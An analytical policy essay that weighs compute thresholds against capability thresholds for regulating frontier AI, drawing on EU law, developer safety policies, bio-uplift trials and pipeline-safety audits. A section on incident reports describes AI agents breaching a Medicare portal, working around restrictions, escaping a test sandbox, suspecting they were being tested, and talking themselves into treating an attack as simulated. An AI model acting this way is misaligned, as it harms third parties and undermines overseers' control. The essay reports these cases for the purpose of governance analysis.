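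Safeguards are harder to maintain once anyone can download a model, because people can run it on their own machines and remove its restrictions. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. The same capability can therefore carry a different risk half a year later, when downloadable models have it too.

Hooker (2024) notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data. But researchers found these effects in models trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so they don't help regulators choose that figure. These harms also differ from the catastrophic ones that the thresholds are meant to address.

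### Counting missed cases and false alarms

Without a list of models known to be dangerous, a back-test has to use capability as a stand-in for danger. Ho and colleagues publish scores for 17 well-known models, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 list indicates which of them exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below that threshold because they are small. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 2.0 are missing from the list, so they count as below the threshold here. Grok 4 is also missing, but it counts as above both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP because Epoch AI later estimated its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 came out too late to be included, which leaves 16 models, counting two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately.

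The table uses two definitions of a highly capable model. One is a model at least as good as GPT-4, which the European Commission had in mind when it explained the threshold. The other is a model at least as good as GPT-4.5, from February 2025.

| Highly capable means | Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Rightly left alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least GPT-4 | 10²⁵ | 11 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
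| At least GPT-4.5 | 10²⁵ | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| At least GPT-4.5 | 10²⁶ | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The last row leaves out o1 and o3, because Epoch AI judged only that they were above 10²⁵. It also counts GPT-4.5 as a missed case based on an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵, but the true figure could easily be over 10²⁶.

The EU threshold classifies only half of these 16 models correctly by the 2025 standard. It misses three of the nine capable models and flags five of the seven others. Because the sample is so small, this result is compatible with a true miss rate between about 7% and 70%.

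The choice of models also makes the threshold look worse than it is. Ho and colleagues picked notable models, but the threshold is mainly meant to exclude ordinary ones. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP spares regulators from reviewing roughly nine in ten of them. On the other hand, the test is partly circular in a way that favours the threshold. Epoch AI inferred the compute of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and several others from their benchmark scores, so a capable model was more likely to get a high compute estimate.

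All three models missed by the 2025 standard come from OpenAI, which also had larger models above the threshold, so regulators would have been dealing with the company anyway. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, is a more serious miss. Its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and no DeepSeek model appears on Epoch AI's list. It scored 65.9 on MIRI's index, compared with 21.5 for the original GPT-4 and 49.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used roughly nine times as much compute as the DeepSeek model. A European regulator relying on the 10²⁵ presumption alone would have had no reason to look at the model.

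### How many models will cross the lines?

A threshold can also fail by catching more models than a regulator can examine. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models would exceed each line by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
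| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast starts from a projection of the world's total AI compute, assumes that 30% to 40% of it will go to training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The method was also run on 2020 to 2023, but it was fitted partly to data from those years, so this was closer to calibration than to validation.

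Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar method and forecasts about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those figures would give roughly 110 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. The two forecasts share a database and many assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

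It is too early to say whether either is right. Epoch AI's mid-2025 count of 33 fits Kumar and Manning's starting point, but was made only a few months after it. If the number of models grew at a constant rate from their starting point to their median, there would be about 65 models above 10²⁵ and about 11 above 10²⁶ in December 2026. Not all of these would fall under the AI Act. Epoch AI's 33 include three video generators, which may not count as general-purpose AI, and a Llama model that Meta was still training.

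Checking the forecast will get harder if developers keep their figures private. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Frontier training compute had been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by summer 2026. Either growth slowed, or a developer completed a run that large without making it public. The legal thresholds should eventually help, since developers have to tell the European Commission when they cross 10²⁵ FLOP.

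Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could plan for. But like a raised threshold, it would stop covering older models even though they are no less capable than before.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

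In a 2024 essay, Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued that compute thresholds were short-sighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, small models were overtaking large ones, and the thresholds ignored compute used after training. Hooker also noted that no law had a stated reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. The essay recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of newly released models, and an index that combines several measures.

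Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for. They argued that a first filter has to be cheap, hard to evade and available before a model is released. Compute meets those conditions, while capability tests and user numbers come later and cost more. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the same year, adds that without such a filter regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including those from small startups.

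Later data support Hooker's view that the relationship is changing. DeepSeek's model did far better than GPT-4 with less than a fifth of the compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two scores show how much performance can change after training ends. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to weaken the thresholds gradually. But at the rates in the earlier table, a tenfold gain takes between seven months and a little over two years, which is fast compared with the time it takes to amend a law.

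Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters instead of compute. For example, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters, but Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama-3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³, roughly a fifth as much. That difference is still striking, but it is much smaller than the difference in parameters. The relationship between compute and capability is also more predictable than the essay implies. Ho and colleagues found that it is close to a straight line within a family of models that share a recipe.

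Heim and Koessler predicted in their Transformer article that new dangers would probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. GPT-5 is a counterexample to the literal prediction, since it set records with less compute than its predecessor. The prediction has held up reasonably well, however, when applied to a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 and o3, the most capable models for which Epoch AI had a compute estimate, were both above the threshold, and most of the smaller models that came close to them in capability had larger counterparts from the same company.

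The two sides are mostly right, but about different uses of a compute threshold. A threshold is a decent way to find the developers who are likely to reach a new capability first, but a poor way to track everyone who has that capability a year or two later. The AI Act uses one number for both purposes, because the developer of a model above the threshold takes on duties both because the model is among the leading ones and because it could cause harm.

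This also explains why the same trends lead experts to recommend moving the threshold in opposite directions. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶, which makes sense if the goal is to keep up with the leading models. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a limit meant to prevent dangerous models has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Writing for the expert group that Governor Newsom convened, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend neither direction in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and advise lawmakers to state their goal first.

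### Validation with an expiry date

Engineers can test Stephens's pipeline formula on past fires and expect the physics to hold for the next one, because methane releases the same heat now as when Stephens derived the formula. But the constants linking compute to capability change every year, for reasons nobody fully understands. Even if a compute threshold had correctly classified every model from 2023, that would have been no evidence about DeepSeek's 2025 model.

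A compute threshold can pass validation only as a statistical regularity in a specified group of models over a specified period. For example, the claim might be that, among general-purpose language models released in 2026, those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP include at least 90% of the models that reach a certain score. Whoever tests the claim would have to set the score and the 90% figure in advance, then check the claim on models that were not used to choose the threshold. If the claim held, that would justify using the threshold for that group, and perhaps for a few months afterward.

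How many months depends on the halving time. If regulators can tolerate a drift of a factor of d in the compute needed for a capability, the result stays usable for about

H × log₂(d)

months. For a drift of no more than twofold, this is simply H: eight months on the slowest estimate in the table and two on the fastest. California's yearly review would allow a drift of nearly threefold on the slowest estimate, sixfold on Ho and colleagues' and 57-fold on the fastest. The AI Act sets no fixed schedule for retesting its number.

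Correcting the threshold automatically for efficiency gains is difficult because the size of the correction is so uncertain. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute, though harder to measure. If efficiency improves between twofold and 50-fold a year, the range estimated in Ho's newsletter, then the right adjustment after two years is a factor of between 4 and 2,500. A threshold corrected this way would need testing at least as much as the original.

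MIRI's analysis includes a forecast that can be tested because it specifies a capability, a date and a range of acceptable results. It predicts that by 29 September 2026, the least training compute used by any model to score 65 on its index would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% chance of a figure between 1.9 × 10²² and 1.9 × 10²⁴. The author expected the index to change its mix of tests over time, so a fair check means running the 2025 version on the newer models.

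Regulators could check a compute threshold by testing a random sample of models from just below it. If none of 30 such models reached the chosen capability score, the regulator could use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that less than about 10% of models in that group would reach it. The result would apply only to models like those in the sample, so the regulator would need a new sample once developers changed their training methods.

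## AI capability thresholds and the evidence behind them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that sorts models by what they can do, regardless of training compute. The policies set capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, that call for stronger safeguards. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily, but the policies have become a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

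A model's capabilities are more directly related to harm than its training compute is. But a company still has to infer from a test score how much the model would actually help a user, and from that how much harm would result, with less evidence at each step.

### What the thresholds say

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two biological thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon that might do as much harm as COVID-19.

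Anthropic considers its AI-research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

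OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help with making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher" a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

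Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version set the biological level at the point where a model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm. Its AI-research levels covered substantially speeding up progress compared with historical rates and fully automating a research team's work.

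Each company wrote its definitions without a formula, by imagining a route to catastrophe, called a threat model, and describing the ability that would make it possible. The reasoning behind CB-1 is that far more people hold a science degree than could make such a weapon today, so helping them could greatly increase the number of possible attackers.

The companies have also kept changing the wording. Until early 2026, Anthropic had a lower AI-research threshold, for models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) said in its public log of policy changes in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and kept only the higher threshold. It clarified the higher threshold in April and changed it again in July, so that it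 would not count as crossed if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each change has a sensible explanation, but a threshold is hard to test if its definition keeps changing as models approach it.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, promised to specify tests in advance. The company gave this up in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often, and now looks at all the evidence together. Its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 against CB-2 shows what that involves. In the system card, the safety document published with a model, Anthropic describes several kinds of evidence:

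- Biologists and chemists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide).
- Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop fungus. Independent experts graded the plans.
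- The model designed RNA sequences in a test that 57 skilled people had also taken, and predicted which virus shells would assemble properly.

The biologists gave the model a median rating of 2, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody has yet given any Claude model a 4. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, citing its weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

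These are good reasons, and the crop exercise comes close to the situation CB-2 describes. But Anthropic did not publish a score that would have led to the opposite conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the same decision about the next model, Mythos 5.2, but asked what higher number would have changed it. No plan in that model's crop-style exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and it is unclear whether a 5 would have been enough. CB-2 has no equivalent of the Basel Committee's table for banks, which specifies the results that would change a decision.

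OpenAI's framework also leaves out the details of its tests. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk says Google's framework has the same weakness. It considers the new version an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. It has construct validity if it measures the ability its name suggests. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Many also lacked a clear definition of the ability they were testing.

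The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the tests Anthropic uses for CB-1, is better than most. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virus laboratories, some of which require interpreting an image. Virologists with internet access averaged only about 22% on questions in their own specialities, so the questions are hard and the answers are difficult to look up. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in April 2025 and beat 94% of the experts who took the test.

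The test is less informative about CB-1, which concerns people with basic training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, discussed below, notes that experts wrote the questions in technical language, yet people use the scores to predict how much a model would help a novice. A novice whose cell culture has failed may not know which details to mention, so they may never ask the question the model could answer.

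### Trials with novices

Researchers test the next step directly with a randomised trial. They give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do.

Anthropic ran such a trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude averaged 63% of the marks and those without it 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated from a simple model of the possible harm that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The trial was too small to show where the ratio fell relative to these thresholds. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, and at the extremes of those margins the ratio would be 1.3 or 6.3. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution.

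*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the longer coding tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models often did better alone than when a novice used them, so a model's own score can overstate how much it helps this kind of user. Only ten people answered six of the eight sets, so the trial provides little evidence of how much novices differ from one another.

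The results were much weaker in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest trial of this kind, with 153 novices. Their tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means producing a virus from a DNA copy of its genes. The main measure, registered beforehand, was whether a participant completed three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
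| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, but with only nine successes in total, the true completion rate with AI could be anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without it to nearly three times as high. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

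If Anthropic's limits of 2.8 and 5 applied to laboratory work, that whole interval would fall just below 2.8. This is the best available evidence that models with high benchmark scores did not, in mid-2025, give novices the ability that CB-1 describes. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) had argued the opposite, using examples of models' guidance to conclude that they could already guide motivated users to a weapon. Both findings could be true, because a model may give correct instructions that most beginners fail to carry out in a few weeks but that an unusually persistent person might follow successfully.

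The trial finished in August 2025, however, and the models in it are long out of date. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 after the results appeared in February 2026. A laboratory trial takes most of a year from recruitment to publication, so its results will nearly always apply to models that developers have already replaced.

### From help to harm

Nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to estimate how often real help leads to mass deaths. Analysts instead multiply together estimates for the separate steps. In the simplest model,

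yearly chance of an attack ≈ N × p

where N is the number of people who try each year and p is each one's small chance of success. Suppose one expert thinks 5 people try and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance. The yearly risk is then 0.01%. Another thinks 100 people try, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance, which gives about 5%. If AI makes every attempt five times as likely to succeed, the yearly risk becomes 0.05% on the first expert's figures and over 20% on the second's. Both experts could accept the same trial result and disagree completely about whether it matters. A limit such as Anthropic's 2.8 therefore depends on a baseline risk that no trial measures.

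*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 already had, so by the median expert's estimates the risk had increased fivefold.

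Observation can't show whether that is right, because even if the yearly risk were 1.5%, there would be a 47% chance of no such pandemic in 50 years.

In a 2025 pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray and colleagues tried to tie expert estimates more closely to test results. They showed experts tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and asked how likely an attack would be to succeed if a model could solve those tasks. This makes clear which test result should change which estimate, though the link between them is still the experts' opinion.

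Experts disagree even about a model they have just used. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on Anthropic's scale, while a third gave it a 0, meaning it was no better than a textbook. Since they disagreed this much after hours with the same model, their estimates of N and p are unlikely to be any closer.

### When every new model passes

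Many of the tests behind capability thresholds can rule out a danger but not confirm one. A model that can't answer questions about growing a virus probably can't guide someone through making one. Correct answers don't prove that the model is dangerous, because making a weapon also requires materials, skill and luck.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is dangerous, and it has a test that 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 3%, and if it passes, the chance rises to 67%. A few years later, harmless models have improved so much that 90% of them pass too. A pass, which the company will now see almost every time, raises the estimate only from 30% to 31%.

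Anthropic reached this point with CB-1. It says that it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold, so it treats the model as if it does and applies the safeguards. This is a reasonable response to a test that has stopped working, as long as the safeguards' drawbacks are acceptable. In the public version of the model, the safeguards include filters that block most biology research tasks, which also hinders legitimate biologists.

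CB-2 may be heading the same way. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but in the system card it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR, which reviewed the later decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026.

OpenAI had a similar problem with cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on its unreleased model Astra, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet that level. Whether a company can rule out a level depends on the tests as much as on the model. "Cannot rule out" is the more useful standard for safety, because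 a company that waited for proof of a Critical capability might get that proof from an attack.

### How long a task can a model complete?

Useful tests of AI research ability are running out too. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the company's report, noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them.

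The research group METR tries to avoid a maximum score by measuring time horizons. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

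A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person 27 hours, so the horizon doesn't show that the model can replace a person for that long. In METR's original 2025 study, the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. If success falls with task length along a curve of the same shape, today's best models would have an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours and a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. The 99% figure is a long extrapolation, but it would matter to a lab that wanted to replace its researchers.

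The tasks also need clear right answers and people who can be timed doing them. Research often has neither, although METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Timing people gets more expensive as the tasks get longer. At the current rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so by late 2027 METR would need tasks that take people about 270 hours. Timing three people on each of 50 such tasks would take 20 years of full-time work.

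In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. That is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, including those of Anthropic's testers. In the Mythos 5.2 exercises, 27 of 32 participants said that they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but no group worked without it to test this. Trials with a control group can be hard to run, however. When METR repeated its experiment with newer tools, many programmers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI.

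### One threshold, two answers in two days

Anthropic's AI-research threshold has an advantage over the biological ones because it is partly numerical, but the number produced an awkward result in November 2026.

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. The threshold is 2. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. In the earlier example, a factor of 1.88 would turn a ninefold yearly gain into a 62-fold one, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

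The next day, the company amended the prospectus for its stock market flotation to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the progress Anthropic expects. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", supports this reading.

Zvi argues that Mythos 5.2 itself should have counted, since an interval that includes 2 can't rule 2 out. He also cites METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. This estimate supports his argument less than it seems to, because it refers to a more advanced internal model and because Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling research inputs doesn't necessarily double progress.

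His main point still holds, because the policy does not specify how to treat an estimate whose interval includes the threshold. Mythos 5.2 failed if Anthropic had to show that the model was below 2, but passed if a critic had to show that it was above 2. Anthropic chose between these readings after seeing the result. The July policy would have settled the matter in advance if it had specified which end of the interval counts.

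The choice can affect whether Anthropic must get an outside review. Anthropic must get one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed this threshold. A finding about future models does not obviously make any existing model highly capable.

### What incident reports can test

For pipelines, accident records were the most direct evidence of harm. AI companies began to publish comparable reports in 2026. By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually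 by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

These reports show that such behaviour happens outside staged tests, but not how often, because the companies have not published how many tasks their agents attempted. Nineteen cases would be a rate of about one in 500,000 if the agents had attempted 10 million tasks, and about one in 500 million if they had attempted 10 billion.

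Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop is large, but compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

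The opposite mistake has also happened. A congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Casar quotes Anthropic's account of how Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that the environment was simulated. The letter adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's claim that normal safeguards would have prevented this and two other incidents, because it has withheld the logs.

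Incident reports are most informative about how long problems go unreported or uncorrected. The Australian government did not hear about June's Medicare breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and it took two months for anyone to detect and report it. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not cover some of Anthropic's contractors, leaving 133 million chats without them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

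With delays this long, counts of recent cases are always too low. OpenAI's cases cluster in May and June. Its agents might have behaved better afterwards, or it might not yet have found or published the later cases. The delays also matter for the thresholds, because a company that treats a model as dangerous and relies on safeguards needs to know when those safeguards are off.

Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so real-world harm does not always come first from the most capable models. The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) suggest the same. They run from December 2025 to August 2026 and include biological misuse. Only one, a case of copying a model's outputs, involved Fable or Mythos models. But Anthropic picked the most notable cases, and its strongest models had been available for less time and had stricter filters, so the report can't show that those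 models are safer.

No incident so far has been a catastrophe, so the reports can't be used to test whether CB-1 or CB-2 is set at the right level. Applying the rule of three would require a count of the people who have seriously tried to build a weapon with an AI model. There is also no established way to extrapolate from incidents such as a false police tip to a pandemic.

### Closer to harm, but harder to apply

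The strongest argument for capability thresholds over compute thresholds is that they can cover capable models trained with little compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was far more capable than GPT-4 but fell well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A capability threshold would not have excluded it for using too little compute. Capability thresholds also remain relevant as algorithms improve, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous however little compute it needs.

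The objection to capability thresholds is that nobody can say exactly where they are. They concern something important but are hard to apply consistently. For example, two chemists given the same model rated it 0 and 3. A compute threshold is easy to apply, because two engineers given the same training records will calculate roughly the same FLOP count, but it may not mean much. Outsiders can't validate a threshold unless they can tell which models have crossed it.

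The developer also makes the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer have the final say on its risk assessments, and both work for a company that earns money by releasing models. Still, the record suggests that developers don't act only out of self-interest. Anthropic applied costly safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra before releasing it. In both cases, the company could respond to the threshold by adding safeguards and carrying on. The AI-research threshold is a harder test of good faith because it concerns the speed of the company's own work.

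On balance, capability thresholds target risk better than compute thresholds do, but they are not yet better validated. The evidence for the biological thresholds is one sizeable laboratory trial of outdated models and risk estimates that can differ several hundredfold. Anthropic seems to accept this for legislation, since its proposed federal framework of June 2026 would cover large developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic (2026) adds only that a threshold based on capabilities "may make sense" over time, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

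## Independent audit of thresholds

AI developers write their own capability thresholds and decide when their models have crossed them. Outsiders can check whether a developer followed its policy (a compliance audit) or whether the threshold in that policy is sound (a validity audit). For pipelines, federal and state inspectors routinely carry out compliance audits. It took much longer for anyone to carry out a validity audit of the potential impact radius (PIR) formula.

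### The pipeline formula since 2003

RSPA put the formula into law in December 2003. Almost nineteen years later, the NTSB (2022) recommended that PHMSA revise the calculation to reflect data on accidents and how people respond to them, and asked for a reply within 90 days. It made the recommendation after finding harm outside the formula's circle at Danville and in three earlier accidents.

PHMSA (2023) told Congress that it would "strongly consider" the recommendation. It wrote that it "concurs" with the NTSB's two other recommendations from Danville, which asked it only to send advice to pipeline operators. By then PHMSA had set up a team to review the formula, held a public meeting about it, and was considering "next steps for possible rule revisions".

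In April 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether PHMSA had the data to judge the formula. In 2022, operators with complete records used the formula to identify more than 16,000 miles of high consequence areas, compared with about 4,500 miles under an older method based on counting nearby buildings. GAO found that PHMSA's accident form has three questions about damage beyond the calculated radius, and that operators can answer each one only yes or no. The written descriptions don't always supply the missing details. For example, after Danville, the operator reported the death outside the radius but left out many of the details that the NTSB later published.

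From yes-or-no answers, a regulator can count the formula's failures but not measure them. PHMSA's form records a fire that goes a foot beyond the radius in the same way as one like Sissonville's, where the damage reached 40% beyond it. Three of the 11 fires on Nanney's list went beyond the radius, and a yes-or-no form would show only that. If he measured his distances from the rupture, they also show that a radius 12% larger would have covered all 11 fires, as would the 15% margin that RSPA's staff suggested in 2003. Neither would have been enough at Sissonville.

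PHMSA agreed with GAO's recommendation to work out what further data it needed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in September 2025. By then, PHMSA had carried out the report's two other recommendations, to write an implementation plan for a newer rule and to complete some web pages.

A Senate bill would go further by requiring PHMSA to review the formula against accidents since 2000 and report to Congress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis of the PIPELINE Safety Act of 2025* (2026). PHMSA's investigators would also have to record how far any damage they found extended outside the radius. But to tell whether the formula makes the radius too large, the regulator would also need distances for fires that stayed within it.

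The most thorough review is now under way at the National Academies. The Department of Transportation, to which PHMSA belongs, is paying for it. The committee has four tasks:

- compare the formula's circles with the areas that real accidents affected, as far as the records allow
- review the formula's origins, purpose and assumptions, including whether it is enough to consider only fire and heat
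- if the formula proves faulty, identify alternatives and test them against the accident records too
- advise PHMSA on what data to collect

This is a full validity audit, and the National Academies ask the committee to consider the NTSB's complaint that the assumptions are not cautious enough. But the committee has to judge the formula's accuracy from the records that GAO found deficient. Its instructions don't specify how often, or how far, a fire may extend beyond the circle before the formula counts as inaccurate, so the members will have to choose that standard themselves, with much of the accident data already public.

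The National Academies scheduled the committee's second meeting for 30 September and 1 October 2026. The first day was for gathering information on the study's origin, past accidents and the formula. The committee had published no findings by early December.

### Why outsiders could review the formula

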